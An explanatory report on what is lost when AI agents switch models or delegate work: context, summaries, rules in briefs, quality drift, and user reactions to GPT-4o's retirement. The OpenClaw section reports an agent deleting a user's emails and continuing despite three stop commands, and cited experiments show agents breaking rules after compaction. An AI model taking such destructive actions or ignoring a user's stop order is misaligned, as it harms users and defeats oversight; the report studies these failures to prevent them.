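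A bug in an early version of the test software may be more useful to engineers than the main result. The software kept all conversation histories in one shared store. It worked almost perfectly with 5 conversations at a time, but with 100, conversations overwrote each other. The share of correct answers fell to about 28 percent because Claude was receiving fragments of other people's conversations. In a real shop, this would be a privacy breach as well as a loss of context. Giving each conversation its own copy solved the problem.

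### Forwarding everything or summarising

Sending the new model a summary can cost much less than sending the full history, but the saving depends on which model writes the summary. Assume for simplicity that both models have Fable 5.2's prices. Forwarding the whole 150,000-token conversation from the earlier example then costs $1.20 on the first turn. If the old model is still available, it can read the history from its cache for 3 cents and write a 2,000-token summary for 8 cents. The new model can read that summary for less than 2 cents, which brings the total to about 13 cents.

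In an outage, the old model can't write the summary, so another model has to read the full history first. This raises the total to about $1.30, more than forwarding the history would have cost. A safety fallback has a similar problem, because the classifier may also stop the old model from writing the summary. The shop could avoid this by keeping an up-to-date summary of each conversation, but it would pay for many that it never uses. After the first turn, the price difference between forwarding and summarising is small, since the new model can read the full history from its own cache for about 3 cents a message.

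A summary is better for privacy than the full conversation because it can leave out personal details, although the model that writes it still has to read them. Forwarding everything to a second provider gives another company the customer's old address, her invoices and anything else she mentioned during the week. The second provider may also keep the data for longer. Anthropic stores requests to Fable 5.1 for 30 days, and its API rejects requests from organisations that haven't accepted this. A shop that has promised its customers not to let providers store their data cannot use Fable 5.1 as a backup unless Anthropic grants an exception.

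The full history, provided it fits, is clearly more faithful than a summary, since the summaries that Wang and colleagues tested dropped most user constraints. Anthropic, however, recommends starting again from a single summary when a conversation gets too long. It says this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads, but publishes no figures with that claim. The two views are compatible if "works" means finishing the task, because an agent can finish a task well while ignoring a rule about how to do it.

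The shop should therefore forward the full history whenever it fits in the next model's context window and the shop is allowed to send the customer's data to that model. If it has to summarise, it can copy the refund limit and the customer's requests word for word and summarise only the rest. Anthropic's summarising tool accepts instructions about what to preserve, but an instruction protects those details less reliably than an exact copy.

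### Signs of loss after a switch

A customer can tell that text is missing when the assistant asks for her order number again. If the assistant reopens a decision, such as questioning whether the tank is covered after telling her that it is, it may still have the text but have lost the reasoning behind it. A second lookup of the same order suggests that a tool result was lost. A single model can also repeat itself in a long conversation, so these signs are stronger evidence of lost context when they first appear right after a change of model.

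The token counts on the bill help to distinguish the causes. If the number of input tokens drops sharply at the switch, software has cut or summarised the history. If the number stays about the same but the share read from the cache falls to zero, the history probably arrived intact and the shop paid for the new model to read it. More output tokens in the first reply suggest that the new model is repeating reasoning the previous one had already done.

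For Claude, a developer can ask the API to list the reasoning it has dropped and why. Anthropic uses the reason "model_binding_mismatch" when the conversation has moved to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, which is normal after a fallback. The reason "prefix_binding_mismatch" means that an earlier part of the conversation has changed, often because the shop's own software edited it. Such an edit also invalidates the cache, so if costs stay high for many turns after a switch, the software may be repeatedly rewriting the history.

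## Rules lost between tool calls and delegated tasks

The shop can break its own refund rule even if the same models serve the whole conversation and every message arrives intact. The rule is in the instructions of the model that plans the work, but the call to the refund tool contains only an order number and an amount. A model that takes on part of the work receives only a brief, the short prompt the planning model writes for it.

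### Two correct refunds that break one rule

Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to 100 dollars per customer and passes anything larger to its staff. The customer with the cracked coffee machine adds that a grinder from another order doesn't turn on. The planning model gives each complaint to a separate copy of the small model so the copies can work at the same time.

| Component | What it receives | What it does |
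|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The conversation and the limit of 100 dollars per customer | Writes one brief for each order |
| First delegated model | The machine's order number, the complaint and "refund up to 100 dollars" | Approves 80 dollars |
| Second delegated model | The grinder's order number, the complaint and "refund up to 100 dollars" | Approves 80 dollars |
| Refund tool, first call | The machine's order number and 80 dollars | Checks that 80 is under 100 and pays |
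| Refund tool, second call | The grinder's order number and 80 dollars | Checks that 80 is under 100 and pays |
| Planning model | "Refund issued", twice | Tells the customer that both complaints are settled |

The customer receives 160 dollars, 60 more than the rule allows, because the limit per customer became a limit per refund when the planning model split the work. Every check gave the right result, and every tool call arrived as written, though gateways sometimes damage calls, for example by merging two of them.

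Copying the rule exactly into the briefs would not have helped, because neither delegated model could find out what the other was approving. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

A delegated model can also leave out conditions when it returns its answer. Suppose it reads that the warranty covers a cracked tank only if the customer reports it within 14 days, but returns just "covered". The planning model then promises a refund to a customer who reported the crack on day 20.

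Delegated models normally do not receive the planner's conversation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs that works this way. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a personal assistant with the same design, points out that the link between the models is a prompt. There is no typed contract, meaning a fixed format that software could check, so the result depends on how well the planner words the task.

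### How losses add up along a chain

If a rule survives each handoff with probability p, and losses are independent, it survives n handoffs with probability

p^n

If each handoff preserves a rule with probability p = 0.98, the rule survives ten handoffs with probability 0.82. The shop would lose it in about 18 of 100 ten-step tasks. With five such rules, all five would survive in only 36 percent of these tasks.

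Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that leaves out one kind of rule will probably leave it out again. Suppose the same 2 rules in 100 always disappear at the first handoff and the other 98 never do. The average survival rate is then 0.98 after one handoff and still 0.98 after ten, compared with 0.82 after ten if each handoff independently lost 2% of the rules. But those two rules never get through, and a test that used only the other 98 would find nothing wrong.

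The rate also depends heavily on which model writes the summary. In the programming task with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Both models had the same instruction to preserve the user's constraints.

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tested how distance affects whether a message gets through. Each of 25 agents received an encrypted text that only one other agent could decode, and agents could write only to their neighbours. When the agents stood in a chain, a text needed about 25 transmissions on average to reach its decoder and return, and agents running on the model Gemma4-31B recovered 85 percent of the texts. When all traffic passed through one central agent, they recovered every text. If losses were independent, 85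 percent over 25 transmissions would mean that each transmission succeeded about 99.3 percent of the time. A rule may fare worse than an encrypted text, because a model can weaken it by rewording it without anyone noticing.

### What a brief leaves out

Delegated models often inherit permissions by default. Under the delegation rules in *MS-Eval*, a delegated model gets the tools and workspace permissions of the model above it unless a configuration file overrides them. A small model that only has to read the warranty could therefore also have access to the refund tool. The override may also fail. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming tool, warns that three permissive modes in the parent session take precedence over the delegated model's own permission setting. The software also ignores a misspelled configuration field without reporting it.

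According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how to govern AI agents, a delegated agent must not receive more authority than the agent that delegates to it. The refund example satisfies this rule, since each small model could pay out 100 dollars, no more than the planning model could, but together they could pay out 200. A planner can safely give several models the same permission to read a file, but it has to divide a spending limit among them.

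Numbers can lose their units. If the brief says "80" and the payment system counts in cents, the customer gets 80 cents. Names can become ambiguous. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for the release years of several titles, all of them books, and had it delegate the searches to other copies of itself. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 wrote a brief about a song with the same name, and the second copy correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. The other titles would have suggested a book, but the brief didn't include them.

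GPT-5 added details of this kind to most of its briefs. When it specified whether an older title was a book, a film or something else, it was right 76 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the set-up. It was right only 4 to 6 percent of the time for books published after its training data ended, which is where the second model most needed an accurate brief.

Restrictions from the user are especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues studied real coding sessions and found that summaries lost 36 to 37 percent of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, such as "ask first" and "read only", compared with 6 percent of the requirements for what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. A planner writing a brief has a similar task and may make similar omissions, but these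 figures come only from summaries.

When a delegated task returns only an answer, the model receiving it can mistake a guess for a fact. Stojanovska and colleagues also asked about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, and GPT-5's brief described it as a film. The right book appeared three times in the second copy's search results, but the copy guessed 1913, and the planner adopted that as the final answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in a pipeline of models estimating a probability. The later stages gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

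Information about failed searches can be lost in the same way. When a website blocked access, a single model answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly. With delegation, the figure was 52 to 54 percent, possibly because the planner could not detect the failure and try another source.

### What Cemri and colleagues found in failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of these failures, with 14 kinds in three categories. The team built it from 150 traces, the complete records of agents at work, with the help of six expert annotators. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then applied the classification to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the software kits developers use to connect several agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent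 Systems* (2026) quotes the shares of failures from an earlier version, based on just over 200 traces.

| Category | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Missing or faulty checks of the result | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The categories kept the same order as the collection grew. Few failures involved a plain loss of information. "Loss of conversation history" made up 2.8 percent, and "information withholding", in which an agent fails to pass on something another agent needs, made up 0.85 percent. In 15.7 percent of failures, an agent needlessly repeated a step.

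Lost rules may be common despite these small shares. Most of the tasks test whether the final result is right, so an agent that breaks a rule but reaches the right result may not count as a failure. The two refunds would look like a success because both complaints were settled. The shares also describe how failures divide rather than how often a rule fails to arrive. The traces come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

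Later researchers have extended the classification but have not fully closed this gap. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* treats it as a list of design faults that must be extended to include failures that raise no alarm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, because causes often interact, but it too studies only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Kostromin and colleagues object to judging a run by its final answer alone, so they classify every message as on its path, misrouted, dropped or duplicated. They can do this because they know the shortest correct path in advance, which a shop does not.

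### The agent that deleted a safety researcher's email

Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on her own computer, is a borderline case because a single agent lost the rule from its own history. No planner had to pass it to another model.

The main facts come from Yue's posts of 23 February 2026. The screenshot that Willison describes supports her account, showing the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going until she reached the computer.

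Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had deleted Summer Yue's entire inbox, while Çıtak (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database lists only a reported attempt to delete her emails.

Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was not sure her diagnosis was complete. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one. The loss of her first instruction does not explain why the agent did not follow three new ones. The software may not have passed them to the model until the running commands had finished, though nobody has confirmed this.

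Experiments make her explanation plausible. When Wang and colleagues recreated the situation, their agent deleted emails without permission only after compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether the cause was the shortening of the history or the loss of the rules. None of the models tested broke the rules when they had the full history or a shortened one that kept the rules. When the shortened history omitted the rules, the agents broke them in 87 percent of runs. The rate would probably be lower outside the four areas of work tested, where violations were already common, but the results show that a short brief can be safe if it includes the rules.

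### Whether to split the work at all

Two AI companies gave apparently opposite advice on this question in June 2025. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that every action contains unwritten decisions, so models that work in parallel with partial histories make choices that don't fit together. In his example, two delegated models build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Yan recommended a single continuous agent, with another model to condense its history if the history grows too long.

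Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the opposite design, in which a lead model delegates tasks to several others. This design did about 90 percent better than a single model on the company's own research tests, but used around 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In early versions, vague briefs led delegated models to repeat each other's searches. Anthropic warned that the design was a poor fit for most programming and for tasks in which every agent needs the same context.

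Much of the disagreement arises because Cognition was writing about agents that build one product together, while Anthropic was writing about searches that can run separately. Whether a brief can carry enough information is still disputed. *SemaClaw* argues for splitting the work because a delegated model does its detailed work in its own context window, which keeps the planner's window from filling up.

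Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation on work that should suit Anthropic's design. Each task required looking up several independent facts, such as the growth rates of four countries. They used the same model as planner and searcher, so a difference in ability between the two could not explain the results. Delegation did worse than a single model in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period when the planner had to delegate, and in 22 when it could choose whether to.

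| Set-up | Facts from before the training data ended | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77% | 75% |
| Planner must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Planner may delegate | 74% | 64% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 89 percent alone but 35 percent when it had to delegate. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, did better in six of eight conditions when it had to delegate.

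This is evidence against assuming that independent tasks are safe to delegate, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's result. Each task had only a handful of parts, so a single model was unlikely to fill its context window, and the main advantage of splitting had little chance to show. Anthropic's figure comes from testing its own product, and much of the gain may come from the extra tokens.

How reliably a system delegates also depends on the ability of its models. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of software for business agents, scored the reliability of delegation at 0.85 and 0.86 for its two strongest models, but only 0.42 to 0.45 for its fast, cheap ones. Using a small model as the planner to save money may therefore cause more rules to be left out of the briefs it writes.

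### Repeating a rule or enforcing it

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules in every brief. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends that a brief also state the exact question, the sources and actions allowed, the form of the answer, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The instruction to report uncertainty can prompt a delegated model to write "covered if reported within 14 days" instead of "covered".

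A planner may fail to copy the rules, so the shop can have software copy them instead. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, add any constraint to a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of constraints. On two-choice questions, where guessing is right half the time, the share of answers that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Wang and colleagues tested the list only with summaries, but the shop could also attach one to its briefs.

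A model can still break a rule it has received. In the email experiment, restating the rule reduced unauthorised deletions but did not end them. In one published example, the summary had redescribed the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which may have conflicted with the restated rule. Repeating the refund limit cannot enforce it, because neither delegated model has the other's figure.

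Code can enforce that limit if the refund tool looks up the customer behind each order and keeps a running total for each customer. But if both calls arrive together, the tool may read a total of zero twice and pay both refunds. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the total and record the new payment in one indivisible step. The first call then pays 80 dollars, and the second fails with a message that 20 dollars remain, so the planning model can pass the case to staff. Alternatively, the planning model can give each delegated model a 50-dollar allowance that the tool enforces. This needs no shared total, but it blocks an 80-dollar refund even if the other complaint needs no refund.

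Similarly, a delete command that works only after the user presses a button would have protected Yue's inbox whatever the summary contained. For a "read only" task, the shop can withhold every tool that changes data.

A middle option is typed state, in which the models share a record with named fields, such as the currency, the amount already refunded and the conditions attached to an answer, and software rejects any result with a missing field. This prevents omissions in the fields somebody thought to include, but it can't check whether their contents are correct. Fixed formats also don't always make communication more reliable. In the experiment by Kostromin and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 55 percent of the texts along a chain of agents with typed messages and 96 percent with free text. With the agents arranged in a ring, Gemma4-31B did better with typed messages, recovering 89 percent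 compared with 77 percent with free text. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

| Rule | Repeating it in the brief | Enforcing it in code |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 dollars per customer | Fails when two models work in parallel | Works if the tool keeps a total and recognises the customer |
| "Ask me before you delete anything" | Usually helps, but a model can ignore it | Works if deletion needs the user's approval |
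| "Send nothing to my old address" | Works if the planner copies it and the model obeys | Works for parcels once the address is in a blocked list |
| "Covered if reported within 14 days" | Helps if the brief asks for conditions | Can require a field for conditions, but can't tell if the list is complete |
| "Be patient with upset customers" | The only practical choice | No simple check exists |

The two remedies depend on each other in the case of the old address. The customer mentions it in the middle of a complaint, so a model usually has to recognise her sentence as a rule before code can block the address. If the model misses it, the order looks valid and the parcel goes out. Vinay describes such outputs as correct in form but contrary to the business's rules, and notes that they fail silently.

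The shop should therefore enforce limits on money, deletion and access in code, and put its other rules in briefs. Those limits are easy to state exactly, and a single breach is damaging. To check that both methods are working, an engineer can search stored briefs for the rules they should contain and add up refunds by customer. Checking each refund separately would miss the extra 60 dollars, because both log entries are correct.

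## Changes in quality and tone when another model takes over

A handoff can change the answers even when no context is lost. Suppose the small model has handled the customer's complaint so far and the router sends her next message to the large one. The shop forwards every message, so the large model has the rules and the whole conversation. But the small model wrote the earlier replies in its own length, format and tone, and they may contain mistakes that the large model would not have made.

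### One switch at the last reply

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measures how a conversation history written by one model affects another model that takes over. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. The study compared the second model's score with its score when it wrote the whole conversation itself. This comparison accounts for the fact that a single model can also go wrong by building on its own mistakes.

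The team tested every ordered pair of nine models, 72 switches in all, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers ten questions about it, some of which make sense only given earlier answers. The score, F1, measures how closely the words of the last answer match those of a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions that software can check, such as a required keyword or a maximum length. A conversation counts as a success only if the model's third response satisfies the instructions from all three turns.

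| Benchmark | First model | Model that takes over | Its score when it writes everything | Its score after the switch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 35.4 | −7.6 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 43.9 | −6.1 |
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | 33.3 | 46.5 | +13.1 |
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 77.4 | 73.0 | −4.5 |
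| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano | 68.9 | 73.1 | +4.2 |

These rows include the largest drops and gains, about −8 and +13 points on Multi-IF and about 4 points either way on CoQA. Of the 72 switches, 16 made a statistically significant difference on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, at the 95 percent confidence level. For comparison, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 10 points on Multi-IF when each works alone.

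The effect depends on the direction of the switch. Haiku lost 7.6 points when it followed GPT-5-nano, but GPT-5-nano gained 9.6 when it followed Haiku. Another model's history does not seem harmful in itself, since the average switch raised the score by 2.0 points on Multi-IF and 0.4 on CoQA.

On CoQA, the passage stays in the conversation, so the second model could have checked the earlier answers against it. Khraishi and colleagues infer that it sometimes treated those answers as correct instead, for example about whom "she" referred to. In the shop, the large model might accept the small one's misreading of the warranty even though the conversation includes the warranty.

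For a customer already talking to a weak model, the relevant comparison is between switching and staying. GPT-5-nano alone succeeded in 33.3 percent of Multi-IF conversations, and switching to Haiku recovered only about 2 of the 10 points that separate the two models. Switching from Sonnet to GPT-5-nano for the last reply did not lower the score, which was 46.5 with or without the switch.

### Prefix influence and suffix susceptibility

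The researchers found that they could predict much of the matrix from two numbers for each model. They call the first model's part of the conversation the prefix and the second model's part the suffix. If A is the first model and B the second, the change in score is roughly

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B)

μ is the average change over all pairs. Prefix influence, α, is how much better or worse other models do than average when they take over from A. Suffix susceptibility, β, is how much better or worse B does than average when it continues other models' conversations. A positive β means B tends to benefit from doing so.

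The published matrix for Multi-IF gives these terms for GPT-5-nano and Haiku, in points and rounded:

| Switch | μ | Prefix influence of the first model | Suffix susceptibility of the second model | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano to Haiku | +2.0 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
| Haiku to GPT-5-nano | +2.0 | 0.0 | +7.8 | +9.7 | +9.6 |

The formula is almost exact in one direction but off by 3 points in the other, so GPT-5-nano and Haiku are a worse combination than you would expect from their separate records.

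The formula explained 70 percent of the variation on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF for pairs left out of the calculation. Prefix influence was fairly similar on the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation for suffix susceptibility was only about 0.2. A company could therefore use published results to learn something about which models produce a good history for another model to continue, but it would have to test on its own conversations which models work well with another model's history.

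### How much of the matrix is solid

Some of the gains on Multi-IF come from the first model's work, since the score partly reflects how well that model followed the early instructions, as Khraishi and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-5-nano takes over from Sonnet, it inherits two replies that probably follow more of the instructions than its own would have, and it can copy what works in them. Of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF, 16 were gains. In 13 of the 18, the model taking over was GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the three weakest models on that benchmark.

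The researchers also mention no correction for making 72 comparisons per benchmark. At the 95 percent level, chance would produce three or four significant results on each. They found 16 on one benchmark and 18 on the other. Of those, 6 and 11 respectively were also significant at the 99 percent level, where chance would produce fewer than one per benchmark. The overall pattern is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though individual results may be. Haiku's loss of 7.6 points, the largest in the study, was significant at the 95 percent level but not at 99.

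A less obvious weakness is that all eight comparisons for a given second model share one baseline. On CoQA, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored lower after each of the other eight models, including Sonnet, which does better than DeepSeek when each works alone. DeepSeek may handle unfamiliar histories badly, or its baseline run may have scored high by chance. Either would count as suffix susceptibility under the formula. Running the baseline several times would help distinguish these explanations.

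The test also demanded little of the second model, which wrote a single reply without tools, with reasoning effort set to low where possible. A model that reasons for longer might catch more of its predecessor's mistakes. Over fifty steps, it might also recover from them or make them worse.

### When a coding agent changes model halfway

Later in 2026, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues tested longer handoffs in *The Handoff Tax*, using 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. An agent started with one model and switched to another at one of seven points. The second model received either the full history or none. In both cases it inherited the first model's code changes, so comparing the two shows the effect of the history alone.

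| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Switch with full history | Switch without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Each figure is the share of problems solved among those still unfinished at the switch, which is why the same model has different scores in different rows. The strong models did better without the weak model's history, while the weak models did better with the strong model's history. All four differences were larger than the margin of error.

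When the stronger model took over with the full history, it recovered less than half of the quality gap, 47 percent for Claude and 36 percent for GPT. Continuing Haiku's attempt with Opus cost an average of $1.61 per problem. Starting again with Opus solved more problems and cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded attempt.

Telling the new model that a different one did the earlier work may help only slightly. When Ganz and colleagues tried this with Opus, the share of problems solved rose from 69.3 to 70.5 percent.

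In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had other models finish the work. With the full record of what the first agent had done, the successors solved 6 to 15 percentage points more problems than with the code alone, and needed less than half as many steps. This seems to conflict with the advantage of dropping the history, but the first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and none of the successors did better than Qwen when they had only the code. The weakest successor gained the most. Both studies fit the idea that a history helps a model that is no better than the one that produced it, and can hold back a model that is clearly better.

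Switching models may have different effects in conversations than in programming problems, which state the whole task at the start. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements one message at a time. In these tasks, switching up from Haiku to Opus recovered 86 percent of the gap, while switching down kept only 31 percent, because only the model that receives the last requirement can solve the whole task.

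Multi-IF also adds requirements turn by turn, and the same calculation on its matrix gives similar results. Switching from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Sonnet recovered between 73 and 94 percent of the gap, but switching to Haiku recovered only 22 percent. The shop's customers also add details as they go, so switching late to the large model probably helps more there than in a coding tool.

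### Habits that pass from one model to the next

A strong model's history might help only because it contains more correct results. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Model, Old Habits*, using tasks that run over several sessions, such as a series of purchases that have to fit together. The change in a model's score after it inherited another model's history had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap in ability between the two models. The correlation was still 0.91 when the team compared only runs in which the inherited history and the model's own had the same successes and failures.

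The new model also picked up the old one's way of working. In one shopping task, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally searched with a few words and bought the wrong item. After inheriting the history of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote detailed searches and bought the right one. Conversely, when the large model inherited the small one's history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work hardly more often than the small one did. Choi and colleagues call this behaviour transfer, though they caution that it may not fully explain the changes in score.

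Summarising the history weakened the transfer from the first model to the second. This raised the average score from 23.7 to 29.9 when the large, stronger Qwen model took over from the small one, but lowered it from 28.6 to 14.7 when the small model took over from the large one.

Removing only the hidden reasoning lowered the small model's average even more, from 28.6 to 12.5. This result is relevant to Anthropic's safety fallbacks, which move a conversation to a smaller model that cannot read the larger one's reasoning. The loss in those fallbacks may be much smaller, because Claude is far more capable than the Qwen models and the tasks are different. The study did not cover closed models because their makers do not release the raw reasoning.

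These results complicate the advice to forward the full history whenever it fits. The researchers' own method forwards everything when a weaker model takes over, but when a stronger model takes over, it summarises only the weaker model's work and leaves the user's requests and the stronger model's earlier work unchanged. Over repeated switches, this method beat forwarding everything in all 16 comparisons and beat summarising both models' work in 11. The shop could do the same and summarise only what the small model wrote. A summary could still drop a promise the small model had made to the customer, so the shop would have to copy promises word for word.

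### Differences in style and warmth

Models given the same prompt can work in very different ways. With identical tools and instructions, Haiku took an average of 80 steps on the programming problems in Ganz's study, while Opus took 31. Two models that are equally good at answering customers may differ in how much they write, whether they use bullet points and how readily they apologise. Such habits may pass from one model to the next through the history, which would make a switch less abrupt, but Choi's team measured working habits rather than tone.

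Warmth is harder to measure than the number of steps, and much of what people report about it comes from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as "warmer—like a friend of my heart".

 

Some users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which says no earlier published study had measured whether they were right. The paper's title implies that empathy did not decline. If so, people who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have been reacting to something else, such as a change in phrasing.

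It is also unclear how often people notice an unannounced switch. The programmer who sensed that GPT-5.2 had replaced GPT-5.3-Codex is only one person, and the tool had also become slower. The GPT-4o protests do not show how often people notice, because those users knew that OpenAI had changed the model.

### The loss of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests, but in September it started switching some sensitive conversations to other models, so users could lose GPT-4o just when its tone mattered most to them. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

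Many of the protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described practical dependence on it, such as a creative business built around its output. Some users accepted that GPT-5 might be more capable but still disliked its manner.

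Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 percent cited personalised help or a shared working history.

Both collections consist of posts by people who cared enough to use the hashtag. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so neither study shows how common these feelings were. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers a broader sample of 668,063 Reddit posts about AI assistants. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Opinion partly recovered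 with GPT-5.1.

Users do not always react badly to a new model. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues link to the wider release of Anthropic's programming tool. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the old models without offering a choice, and the autoswitcher broke on launch day. Lai found that posts about losing the choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and concludes that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The reaction to GPT-5 therefore does not show how much users minded the new tone alone.

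Preserving a model's warmth may not be the right goal either. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A customer with a cracked coffee machine is unlikely to miss the small model, but she may well notice if a patient assistant turns curt when she asks about her money.

### Signs in production

A sudden change of format is the easiest sign to detect. The small model may have put the order number on the first line of every reply, while the large one puts it in a table. Software that reads the number from the first line will then fail, though a customer can still find it. An unchanged format proves little, because the new model may continue its predecessor's format even where it violates the shop's instructions.

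Contradictions are more serious. If the small model's reply promises a refund within three days and the large model's reply gives ten, an engineer should first check whether the promise was in the large model's input. If it was missing, the fault is lost context; otherwise, the large model produced a different answer from the same conversation. The large model can also repeat a wrong promise because it is already in the conversation, which leaves no contradiction to reveal the error.

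Complaints that begin right after a switch also suggest that the change of model is the cause, but announcing a switch can prompt complaints too. Posts under #keep4o surged when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, two weeks before it removed the model. Unannounced switches avoid this problem, but a router or cascade often changes models when a conversation is already going badly, so conversations with a switch would look worse than others even if the switch had helped.

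Khraishi and colleagues recommend watching the first replies after a switch. They also suggest replaying stored conversations through the new model, which removes the bias because both models then respond to the same conversations.

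## One written policy, applied differently by different models

A model that takes over can match its predecessor's tone and still make different decisions. Suppose the shop's system prompt says to accept a return after 30 days only if the customer has a good reason. A customer wants to send back a grinder on day 33 because she was travelling. The small model accepts the return, while the large one refuses because she could have posted it before she left. Neither has broken the rule, since the shop never defined "a good reason". This is not policy drift, because both answers are possible on the same afternoon.

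### When the written rule leaves room

A system prompt adds instructions to a model that its developer has already trained to behave in certain ways. Where the prompt leaves a question open, the model's answer depends largely on that training. AI companies train their models on different principles, which some publish as a "constitution" or "model specification".

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when good principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent.

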